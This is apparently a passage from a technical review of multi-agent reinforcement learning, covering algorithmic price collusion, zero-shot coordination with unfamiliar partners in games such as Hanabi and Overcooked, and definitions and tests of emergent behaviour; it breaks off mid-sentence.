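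The 2023 paper also discusses an explanation by Banchio and Mantegazza, who studied memoryless Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. While both agents defect, their estimates for defection fall but their estimates for cooperation don't change, because Q-learning updates only the action just taken. Once defection looks worse, both may switch back to cooperation, and they can keep alternating between the two. The alternation is a failure to learn the best response, even though the rewards resemble those of successful cooperation. With enough random exploration, the agents learn to defect.

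It is harder to tell whether the original 2020 result, which used memory and random exploration, is different. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the fall and recovery of prices after a forced cut. They then tested the learned strategies with learning switched off and concluded that this pattern doesn't establish that punishment keeps prices high. In their account, the strategies deter only a deviation that no optimising firm would choose, and high prices survive "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay".

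Earlier results partly support this criticism. In 92 per cent of the 2020 simulations, prices returned to their long-run level from every possible starting pair, so the recovery was not specific to cheating. Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms punish price increases as well as cuts. In another experiment by Deng and colleagues, a frozen Q-learner's strategy evidently didn't deter newly trained DQN and PPO sellers, which undercut it and earned more than monopoly profits while its own profit fell to about the competitive level.

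But Calvano and colleagues had also calculated the best response to each frozen strategy, which is a much stronger test than a single forced price cut. At their main settings, both algorithms were playing a best response along the path of play in about half the simulations. On average, switching to the best response would have raised an algorithm's discounted profits by only 0.2 per cent, so undercutting is unlikely to have been very profitable against those strategies.

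The amount of exploration may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2020 study, best responses were much more common when the algorithms explored extensively. Deng's Q-learners also earned lower profit gains than Calvano's, which suggests that the two sets of learners had learned different strategies. Repeating the exact best-response calculation on all the frozen strategies would show how much a firm could gain by deviating from each. For now, the evidence for learned punishment is strongest in tabular learners that explore extensively, and much weaker in deep learners.

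Other evidence is mixed. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that firms can reach high prices without threats, using a simple procedure that estimates demand and then picks the best price. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, as we would expect if collusion came from incomplete learning. However, constant exploration also makes punishment harder to learn, because a rival that often sets random prices cannot respond consistently.

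How to prevent high prices depends on whether sellers have learned to punish undercutting or have never learned to undercut. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds a penalty to the learning rule that is designed to eliminate equilibria supported by threats. This could work against learned punishment, but if sellers had never learned to undercut, there would be no threat to remove. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Frick, margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms but did not change significantly when only one station had. This pattern suggests that interaction between the algorithms raised prices, but it does not show which of the two explanations is correct.

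## Playing with partners not met in training

The frozen Q-learning seller lost its extra profit once newly trained sellers undercut it. Agents can do just as badly with unfamiliar partners that have the same goal. Agents that learn together come to rely on each other's habits, and a person or a partner from another training run may have different ones. The resulting drop in performance varies enormously between games and also depends on details of training that many researchers had not thought to vary.

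### Two conventions that do not mix

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of an open grid, with two green squares at equal distances from both. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 3 on every step when the agents are on different green squares.

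Two conventions are equally good: red goes up and blue goes down, or the reverse. Either way, each agent loses a point on each of the 3 steps it takes to reach the squares and then earns 2 points on each of the remaining 97, finishing with $97\times2-3=191$. When a red agent from a run that learned the first convention is paired with a blue agent from a run that learned the second, both go up. If neither adjusts, each loses a point on all 100 steps.

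Training does little to prepare them to adjust. Once red reliably goes up and blue goes down, neither gains by trying anything else. Red therefore rarely sees blue on the upper square and learns almost nothing about what to do when that happens. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, because partners that have adapted to each other determine which situations come up in training.

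### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of swapping partners. They repeated the same two-player experiment with different seeds and then paired every player 1 with every player 2. The results form a square table of joint-policy correlation. Its diagonal holds the total returns of pairs that trained together, and the other entries hold those of pairs from separate runs. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

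$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

On the smallest map of a laser-tag game, pairs of agents that had trained together averaged 30.44. Pairs that had not trained together averaged 20.03, or 34.2 per cent less, even though all the agents had trained under identical conditions.

| Game | Independent: together | Independent: mixed | Loss (%) | Mixture-trained: together | Mixture-trained: mixed | Loss (%) |
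|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.6 |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1 |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.1 |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3 | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7 |
| Path-finding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2 | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1.5 |

(The losses here follow from the returns. For the middle map the paper prints 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, which do not match its own averages.)

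The loss grew with the map because the agents could see less of it at once and had to guess more about where the other would be. The loss almost vanished in gathering, which in this version has apples but no tagging, and in path-finding, where each agent only has to reach its own destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that neither game requires coordination, so an agent's policy works about equally well with any competent partner.

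Laser tag is an odd test of coordination because an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice and its target loses none, so the total return only counts successful tags. Mixed pairs may have failed to find each other, aimed worse or dodged better, and the total doesn't show which. The learner was Reactor, a relative of DQN that uses a recurrent network, but Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with DQN.

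They addressed this by training agents against mixtures of policies. They arranged the agents in levels, starting with one that acts at random. At each higher level, an agent learned a best response to a mixture of the other player's policies from all lower levels, with a minimum share for each policy. With ten levels, the loss on the largest map fell from 71.7 to 15 per cent, and the return of mixed pairs nearly tripled. Three levels were enough to cut the loss to 24.6 per cent. In path-finding, where there was no such loss to reduce, the method lowered returns by about a sixth.

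This paper also introduced PSRO, which later did poorly when researchers measured its exploitability. Training against a mixture of policies can evidently make an agent a better partner without making it hard to exploit.

### Hanabi and zero-shot coordination

Hanabi players almost have to develop conventions, because they can tell each other about their hidden cards only through a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. One pair might use "this card is red" to mean "play it now", while another might mean "keep it".

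In Hanabi, the best possible score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes an experiment by Bard and colleagues in which independently trained agents scored 20 to 22 points with their own partners but 0 to 5 when paired with one another. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed a somewhat easier test, in which the agent first receives ten sample games played by its new teammates.

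In zero-shot coordination, agents have no sample games to learn from and must cooperate at first meeting, usually with partners trained separately by the same algorithm. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced the problem with a lever game, for which *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gives the full payoffs. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they receive the amount written on it, which is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

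Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose one of the nine because the reward is higher. Two agents from separate runs will then match only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of about 0.11. With an unfamiliar partner, the 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one both players can distinguish from the rest.

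The Other-Play algorithm builds this reasoning into training by relabelling one partner's view of the game at random. If $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers, the agents maximise

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\phi\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

With Other-Play's relabelling, a habit of pulling lever 3 no longer works, because the partner's lever 3 may be lever 7. However, the designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance, and relabelling does not remove every arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which players who matched in the first round can either both repeat their choice or both switch. Both plans are optimal under Other-Play, but a player who repeats will not match a partner who switches.

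Researchers usually report the gap between average self-play and cross-play scores over several seeds. This assumes that seeds stand in for independent developers, who would also write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by training Other-Play with 22 variants of independent PPO in Yokai, a cooperative game designed as an alternative to Hanabi. They discarded the 11 variants with weak self-play. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another, so the differences in code hardly affected scores, at least in this game.

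A small gap between seeds can be misleading, because every run may have converged on the same convention. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) notes that Hanabi agents trained with Rainbow, an improved DQN, played well with Rainbow agents from other seeds but failed with hand-written agents.

### Plain PPO with a larger entropy bonus

For several years, most researchers thought Hanabi needed specialised algorithms. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used standard independent PPO but raised the weight on its entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. After training, each agent always took its most probable action.

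| Players | Self-play, low entropy | Cross-play, low entropy | Self-play, high entropy | Cross-play, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Each setting had only four or five seeds, but the differences are far too large for that to matter much. With two players, plain PPO achieved a higher cross-play score than the best earlier specialised method, which scored 24.30.

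A one-round game from the paper shows how this works. Both players receive the number where their choices meet:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained in self-play settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2, but agents from runs that settled on different actions earn −2 when paired. Against a partner that acts at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn 1/3 on average, while action 3 earns 1. A strong entropy bonus keeps partners random enough for action 3 to have the highest expected reward. The same kind of averaging misled the learners in the climbing game, but here it leads them to the one action that works with any partner.

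A short calculation gives the necessary strength of the bonus. Suppose both players choose actions 1 and 2 with probability $a$ each, and one of them then starts to favour action 1 by a small amount $d$. For its partner, action 1 is now worth $4d$ more than action 2. With an entropy weight of $\eta$, the partner responds by favouring action 1 by about $4ad/\eta$. As the players keep responding to each other, this preference grows if $\eta<4a$ and dies out if $\eta>4a$. At the threshold, $a$ is about 0.27, so $\eta$ is about 1.1. Forkel and colleagues found the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

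They also proved that every cooperative game of this kind has such a threshold. Above it, learning reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable actions alike. The proof covers policies stored as tables and trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

The policy that all the runs agree on may be a bad one. In another of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off, which means nothing without a convention. She can also give up points to show Bob the animal, or quit and receive 1 point. When showing the animal takes 3 points, high entropy leads to the sensible policy of showing it, which earns 7. When it takes 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but Alice learns to quit because Bob is too random during training to use what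 he sees.

Yokai seems to be such a game, since the gap there closed only once the agents could no longer learn to play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that in one card game the gap stayed open however large the bonus, and that in a newer version of the cooking game Overcooked it closed only after self-play had become much worse.

Even so, the result casts doubt on many comparisons that use independent PPO as a weak baseline. For example, *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) found that independent PPO's score in Hanabi dropped drastically in cross-play, and that the drop was smaller with a modified objective. The paper used an entropy weight of 0.001, a fiftieth of the one that worked for Forkel and colleagues.

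### Melting Pot: majorities and minorities

Hanabi partners always want the same thing. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, extended the test to competitive and mixed games. They call the physical part of a game, such as its map and rules, the substrate. Researchers may train a group of agents on it for as long as they like. The test then adds a background population, a set of agents that the trained group has never met. Leibo and colleagues built 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios, of three types:

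- In resident mode, the trained agents are the majority. This tests whether their way of doing things survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to fit in with the conventions of others.
- In universalisation mode there are no strangers, but every player is a copy of the same trained agent.

The background agents were also trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards designed to produce particular habits. In Clean Up, for example, one kind of agent cleans the river only if others are cleaning it. The score is the average return of only the agents being tested, and the researchers rescaled it so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1.

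Of the three algorithms tested, V-MPO, a single-agent method newer than A3C, had the best average score. OPRE, which was designed for several agents, came second, and A3C came third. V-MPO's lead came from competitive games, and in mixed games all three performed about equally. OPRE's multi-agent design therefore gave it no clear advantage with partners it had not met in training, although each algorithm had only one training run per substrate.

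Many agents scored well with their training partners but badly in tests with new ones. This was clearest for agents trained to maximise the group's average reward. In Stag Hunt, they did about as well in training as agents trained on their own rewards, but they had met only cooperators, and background agents that defected could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random.

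In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with OPRE did well in training but poorly under universalisation, where every player was a copy of one agent. Some agents had specialised in one part of the work and depended on others to do the rest.

The researchers also trained A3C agents directly on each test scenario to estimate the best achievable score. In some competitive games, these agents scored lower than agents that had never trained with the background population, probably because the directly trained agents faced strong opponents from the start and had no chance to improve gradually.

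*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the same protocol. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapted resident and visitor modes to language models.

### A new teammate for drones and observers

LeRoy and Kolb (2025) argue in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* that independent PPO may not need to train with varied partners. In their environment, two drones chase moving targets and two observers help the drones see targets that are out of range. They compared ordinary independent PPO with a version in which each role's policy switched randomly between PPO, DQN and A2C from episode to episode. They then replaced one policy per episode with a double DQN agent that neither version had trained with.

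| Method | Original team | With a new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating partners | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| PPO with shared parameters | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

Independent PPO's performance did not drop when its teammate changed, which is the best evidence for the title's claim. The comparison with rotating partners is weaker evidence. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the two methods match on the grounds that the standard deviations are large and overlap, but a standard deviation measures the spread of individual results, not the uncertainty in the mean. If these standard deviations are across episodes, a difference of 45 points would be about two standard errors with roughly 110 test episodes per method. Training with rotating partners may well be better, though it used three times as much training in total, and its agents had practised with DQN, which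 is closely related to the new teammate's algorithm.

The shared-parameter agents reveal nothing about unfamiliar partners, since they never learned to play with familiar ones.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent PPO copes with unfamiliar partners in the drone game because its training partners keep changing as they learn, which stops it from relying on any one habit. But training partners also change in Hanabi, where four-player teams trained with a low entropy weight scored only 0.31 in cross-play. A simpler explanation is that the drone game resembles gathering and needs few conventions. Replacing a teammate with one that moves at random would show how much the team depends on the original.

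### Stand-ins for human partners

Developers care most about human partners, but testing with people is slow and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built artificial Hanabi players that imitate humans. They first trained networks to predict the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. Pure imitation was brittle, and in three-player games the imitators scored zero about 70 per cent of the time. Training them further with independent PPO, while penalising departures from human play, cut that share to below 1 per cent.

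Other researchers can use only 3,079 of the human games for training, and they get a single run of 1,000 test games with the stand-ins. These are the average scores:

| Training method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator, limited data | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play, no human data | 14.01 | 11.55 |
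| Other-Play, no human data | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| PPO kept close to an imitator, limited data | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Independent PPO, no human data | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Imitation alone, limited data | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitator, all the data | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Independent PPO had a median score of 0 with three players, so at least half its games ended in failure. This baseline was a single training run of a network without memory. Forkel and colleagues later found that such networks need a much larger entropy bonus to become compatible, so independent PPO could probably score higher than 10.16 with these partners.

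Off-belief learning scored highest among the methods that used no human data. It trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them, which prevents them from giving hints private meanings. Fictitious co-play trains one agent with many self-play agents saved at different stages of training. Even with 144 of these partners, it scored 7 points less than off-belief learning. Training with many partners seems to be of limited use if none of them plays the way people do.

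The stand-ins represent one community that follows a shared set of written strategies, and a casual player might give hints quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the stand-ins against real people.

### Many kitchens and many cooks

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for each dish they deliver. Most earlier work trained agents on one kitchen and varied the partners. Jha and colleagues instead varied the kitchens, training independent PPO in self-play on layouts from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ of them.

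In the game with the green squares, the same approach scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid it had never seen, where perfect play scores about 0.955. Agents trained only on that grid did much worse. In Overcooked, agents trained on many kitchens had the best cross-play scores on five standard kitchens they had not trained on. On 100 further kitchens, the methods that train in a single kitchen with varied partners scored zero. When the kitchen keeps changing, agents can't rely on a habit such as always circling clockwise, so they have to learn something more general, such as keeping out of each other's way.

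In games with 80 human participants, agents trained on many kitchens scored higher than those trained by fictitious co-play but lower than E3T agents, which had practised in the test kitchens. E3T makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. People still rated the agents trained on many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them least often.

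Training in varied environments does not always prevent agents from forming private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents have to wait together at one of two goals. Agents trained in self-play with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with a method that combines partner and environment diversity.

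The combined method first trains six agents in self-play across many environments and saves frozen copies of each at several stages of learning. It then trains a new PPO agent with these copies as partners, again across many environments. The new agent must also predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than five other methods, including training on many kitchens without the saved partners. The study did not test E3T, the earlier leader, so it does not show whether the new method beats it.

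Prediction was important to the method. Removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores, and Jha and colleagues had not obtained good results when they used a standard network with many partners and many kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also argue that varying partners is often not enough. They create virtual variations of a game by blocking some of its states, and report good results with human partners.

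### The algorithm or the partners

Self-play rewards an agent for doing well with its current partner, and a private convention is an effective way to do that. A centralised critic would not obviously prevent such conventions, because it learns to predict the returns of the same team. Wolski and colleagues describe arbitrary conventions as typical of standard multi-agent algorithms, so the problem is not specific to independent learning.

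The results with human stand-ins are the strongest evidence that poor scores with new partners come from the choice of training partners. Training with an imitator built from 1,858 two-player games nearly doubled the score of independent PPO, and training with an imitator built from all the data raised it to 22.59, about as high as the stand-ins score with each other. However, the second imitator is very similar to the test partners, and developers will rarely have such a good copy of the people their agent will meet.

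But Forkel and colleagues almost closed the gap in Hanabi without changing the partners, and Jha and colleagues greatly reduced it in Overcooked by changing only the kitchens. Like Other-Play and training against mixtures, these methods make arbitrary habits unreliable during training, whether by adding noise to the partner's actions, relabelling the levers, replacing the partner or changing the kitchen layout. An agent trained with a single partner can avoid private conventions if something else in training keeps disrupting them.

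Nobody seems to have compared these sources of disruption fairly in one game. Zhang and colleagues trained their combined agent with an entropy weight of 0.005. In some Overcooked kitchens, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play kept improving up to a weight of 0.5, a hundred times larger. Some of the advantage of training with many partners might disappear if the self-play agents trained with a much larger entropy weight.

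## Which behaviours count as emergent

Researchers use "emergent" in several senses, so a behaviour can meet one definition but not another. The private conventions of Hanabi agents are emergent by most definitions, since nobody programmed them and they exist only between partners. Tampuu and colleagues described slow serving in Pong as part of an emergent strategy, although an agent might learn it without a second learner.

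### Four senses of the word

Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives an influential philosophical definition. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the system's parts and from outside conditions, but only by simulating the system.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One five-cell pattern, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out where it will be after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders irregularly. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run the rules.

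Even a far faster calculator would still have to simulate, so the need for simulation does not come from human ignorance. Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts, and finds the strong version "uncomfortably like magic".

Weak emergence does not separate multi-agent behaviour from other learned behaviour. There is usually no way to find out what a DQN agent will do in an Atari game except to train it, so its behaviour probably qualifies even when it plays alone. By contrast, the spiral in matching pennies comes entirely from two learners reacting to each other, yet it has a formula. Until the players reach the boundary, their distance from equilibrium after $t$ steps is

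$$r_t=(1+16\alpha^2)^{t/2}\,r_0$$

Nobody has to compute the steps in between, so the spiral is not weakly emergent.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain adds the condition that the states must be compressible, meaning that they can be described in less space than a full record of them would take. This excludes patternless noise, but the lone DQN agent's behaviour still qualifies.

A common definition of emergence in research on multi-agent systems uses two levels of description, the parts and the whole. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) says that a system shows emergence when interactions between its parts produce coherent patterns in the whole that are new relative to the parts. A traffic jam is an example because it exists only among many cars and persists as some leave and others join. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Abbas, Shaheen and Amin,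 2015) adopts this definition and contrasts emergent organisation with organisation that a designer specifies.

De Wolf and Holvoet distinguish emergence from self-organisation, in which a system acquires and maintains structure without outside control. Either can occur without the other. They also expect an emergent pattern to survive when individual parts are replaced. A Hanabi convention survives if a copy of the same network replaces one player, but it can collapse if the replacement comes from another training run, so whether the convention is robust in their sense depends on which players count as equivalent parts.

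Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a formal test for engineers who combine separately developed agents. Let $\mathcal F$ be a specification that is either true or false of a policy. The joint policy $\pi$ has an emergent property if

$$\mathcal F(\pi)\neq\mathcal F(\pi_1)\wedge\dots\wedge\mathcal F(\pi_N)$$

In other words, the verdict on the agents together differs from the combined verdicts on each agent alone.

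A2C agents were trained separately and then put into the same small grid world. Each agent lost 1 point per step and gained 50 for reaching a target. In one world, two agents had to pass through the same door to reach their targets. Each could reach its target when alone, but together they started at equal distances from the door, arrived at the same time and blocked each other until the episode ended. In another world, one agent followed its partner from coin to coin without collecting any. This kind of wasted effort appeared in 15 of 20 random coin layouts.

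Sending one agent on a short detour cleared the blocked door, and the pair then needed 13 steps on average. Only six of the ten training runs for this task had converged, but the detour worked the same way for the policies tested.

Agents that planned their routes without learning also showed both problems, so the test detects effects of interaction, but not necessarily of learning together. The result also depends heavily on the specification. If the specification is "this player wins", two Pong players that each beat the built-in opponent cannot both satisfy it against each other, so the pair counts as emergent however it plays. Elsewhere in the paper, Altmann and colleagues use "emergent" more narrowly, only for failures in which the agents meet their individual specifications but the system does not meet its intended one.

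In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish new behaviour by individual agents from collective agency. A termite colony illustrates collective agency because it builds a mound that no single termite could, and treating the colony as if it had that goal helps to predict what it does. They classify the tool use in hide-and-seek and the movement skills in wrestling as new individual behaviour, and attribute both to selection pressure from other agents. At the time, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models.

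Some behaviours fall between the two. The endless horizontal rally in Pong is a behaviour of the pair, because one player cannot rally alone. But attributing a goal to the pair does not help predict the rally, since each player's reward already explains it.

### The objection that everything is emergent

Reinforcement learning is meant to find behaviour that nobody has programmed. If "emergent" means only "not programmed", it means the same as "learned". Grupen (2023) comes close to this usage in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, which describes self-play as a setting where "every decision is an emergent behavior". Hammond and colleagues accept that in one sense everything they study emerges from multi-agent systems, and Bedau considers weak emergence widespread in all complex systems.

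The objection is right about behaviour that is merely unprogrammed, but it does not apply to narrower claims that an experiment or a calculation can check. Five questions separate the claims that the word tends to run together:

- Does the behaviour itself earn reward? If it does, the designer specified it in the reward function rather than in the program.
- Does it vanish when the other agents are absent, follow a script or stay frozen? Removing them shows whether the behaviour needs company. Replacing them with scripted or frozen agents shows whether it needs other learners.
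- Does it recur across seeds? If so, it probably reflects the game and the algorithm rather than luck. Conventions are an exception, because different runs can be expected to settle on different ones.
- Did anyone predict it? A surprise shows what the designers had overlooked, which may be a fact about the physics of the simulator and not about interaction.
- Would a solver, a program that computes best responses or equilibria, find it too? If it would, the rules and rewards are enough to explain the behaviour. If not, the explanation has to include how the agents learned.

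The answer to the second question depends on whether the other agents are absent during training or only afterwards. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, for example, simulated clams learned to swim to richer sites only when they were crowded, but they kept doing so without the crowd.

### Different answers for different behaviours

The answers do not line up. A behaviour can be unrewarded but fully predictable, or surprising but within reach of a solver:

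| Behaviour | Earns reward itself | Needs another learner | Researchers expected it | A solver would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow serving in Pong | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Tagging for scarce apples | No | Needs a rival, perhaps not a learning one | Yes | Yes, where it pays |
| Wrestlers' early standing and walking | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Riding boxes in hide-and-seek | No | Unknown | No | Probably |
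| High prices | Through profit | Disputed | As a possibility | Depends on memory |

Slow serving follows from discounting when scoring brings no positive reward ($\rho\le0$). Let $C$ be the discounted penalty that an agent expects from the moment it serves. If it waits $k$ steps first, the value is

$$V(k)=-\gamma^k C$$

which gets closer to zero the longer it waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, a wait of 400 steps reduces the expected penalty to about 2 per cent of its original size. The other player does not have to learn for this to hold. A scripted opponent would do, as long as the agent expected to lose some points.

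When Tampuu and colleagues chose serving time as a metric, they noted that some reward schemes might give agents a reason to avoid restarting the game. Slow serving then appeared at all five settings with $\rho\le0$, each with its own pair of networks. The study lacks a control in which a DQN is trained on the same penalties against a scripted player. If that DQN also stopped serving, as the calculation suggests, slow serving would result from the reward rather than from two learners interacting.

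The horizontal rally is a better candidate for emergent behaviour. The reward favours keeping the ball in play, so a solver would also find some way to do it, but not necessarily with both paddles at the upper edge of the screen. That location reflects how DQN explores, since random exploratory moves do less harm there.

Tagging in Gathering earns no points, and an agent with no rival would only waste time by firing. Tagging was not a surprise, however, because Leibo and colleagues set out to test whether conflict would emerge where apples were scarce, and found that it did. Agents' tagging varied with the scarcity of apples and how long a tagged agent was removed, which is good evidence that tagging depends on what the tagger gains. But the rival was always another learner. Training against a scripted agent that only collected apples would show how much the rival's learning adds, because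 the incentive to tag would be much the same. A rival that learns to dodge or fire back could make tagging more or less common.

Early movement in the wrestling games is the clearest case of behaviour that the designers asked for, because Bansal and colleagues rewarded standing and moving forward, using terms from earlier single-agent work. Many of the later skills, such as ducking under an arm, had no reward term of their own. These are better candidates for emergent behaviour, although they often differed between seeds, so a particular trick may be weak evidence about the game. Bansal and colleagues did not keep the same reward for winning and train a wrestler against an opponent that never improved. Gleave and colleagues later trained agents against frozen opponents in the same games, and some of them won by kneeling or lying on the ground. But they were looking for weaknesses in finished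 agents and did not repeat the original training with only the opponent changed. It is therefore plausible, but not demonstrated, that the later skills arose because the opponent was also learning.

The designers of hide-and-seek did not expect the seekers to ride boxes, but someone who had studied the simulator's movement rules closely might have predicted it. Single agents also exploit flaws in simulators, but here the hiders gave the seekers a reason to use the flaw, because their shelters and locked ramps left no easier way in.

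Researchers could test whether the hiders had to be learning by training seekers against scripted hiders that always build a shelter and lock the ramps. If the seekers still learned to ride boxes, a fixed obstacle would be enough to produce the behaviour. Baker and colleagues compared their agents with agents that had no opponents and were rewarded for exploring novel states. This is only a partial control, because it removed the opponents and changed the reward at the same time.

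High prices are harder to classify, even though economists have run more of the relevant tests. If sellers remember past prices, a solver could find an equilibrium with high prices backed by punishment or one with competitive prices. Without memory, only incomplete learning can explain high prices. Tests against frozen sellers give conflicting evidence, and researchers disagree about whether the sellers have learned a strategy or failed to learn one. In either case, the prices come from interaction.

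Two recent studies compared training with and without other learners and got different results. In *SPIRAL*, language models improved more through self-play than against fixed opponents. In *DriveZero*, a car that was the only learner on the road drove about as well as cars trained by self-play. Researchers therefore can't assume that the behaviours seen in wrestling or hide-and-seek depended on having opponents that were also learning.

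If "emergent" is to mean more than "learned", the best requirement seems to be that the behaviour depends on other learners. Surprise is a poor criterion because it varies with the observer. Requiring that a solver could not find the behaviour would often exclude behaviour that agents would never have learned alone. Slow serving probably does not depend on other learners, and early walking clearly does not. Tagging meets the requirement if any rival counts, but if the rival must be learning, it has not yet been shown to do so.

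### Attempts to measure emergence

Hammond and colleagues describe two general approaches to measuring emergence. In the first, researchers choose a behaviour in advance and look for its presence or cause. In the second, they compare a description of the parts with a description of the whole and treat what appears only in the description of the whole as emergent. Hammond and colleagues note that both approaches require a lot of computation and that nobody has convincingly shown them to be useful in practice.

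Some methods can detect patterns that researchers have not named beforehand. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sharma and colleagues turned agents' movements into heat maps and grouped similar ones. This can show that a team has a few distinct ways of reaching a target, but not whether the agents respond to each other. The paper also describes how Kalantari and colleagues used entropy to monitor and adjust a system while it ran. A fall in entropy indicates more order, which is closer to De Wolf and Holvoet's idea of self-organisation than to emergence.

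Grupen measured the influence between agents more directly, in a game where pursuers chase a faster evader. The pursuers learned with a version of DDPG, a single-agent algorithm for continuous actions, and practised on gradually harder versions of the game. They could still catch the evader when moving at half its speed, while every competing method failed once the pursuers' speed fell below 80 per cent of the evader's. Instantaneous coordination, a measure of how much a pursuer's position influences its teammates, reached 0.375 bits per step and rose as the pursuers became slower and had to rely more on teamwork.

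But Grupen also found what the thesis calls phantom coordination. Pursuers that followed independent greedy strategies sometimes formed a triangle around the evader, and the measure registered this as coordination. The standard formula for mutual information shows how such an error can arise:

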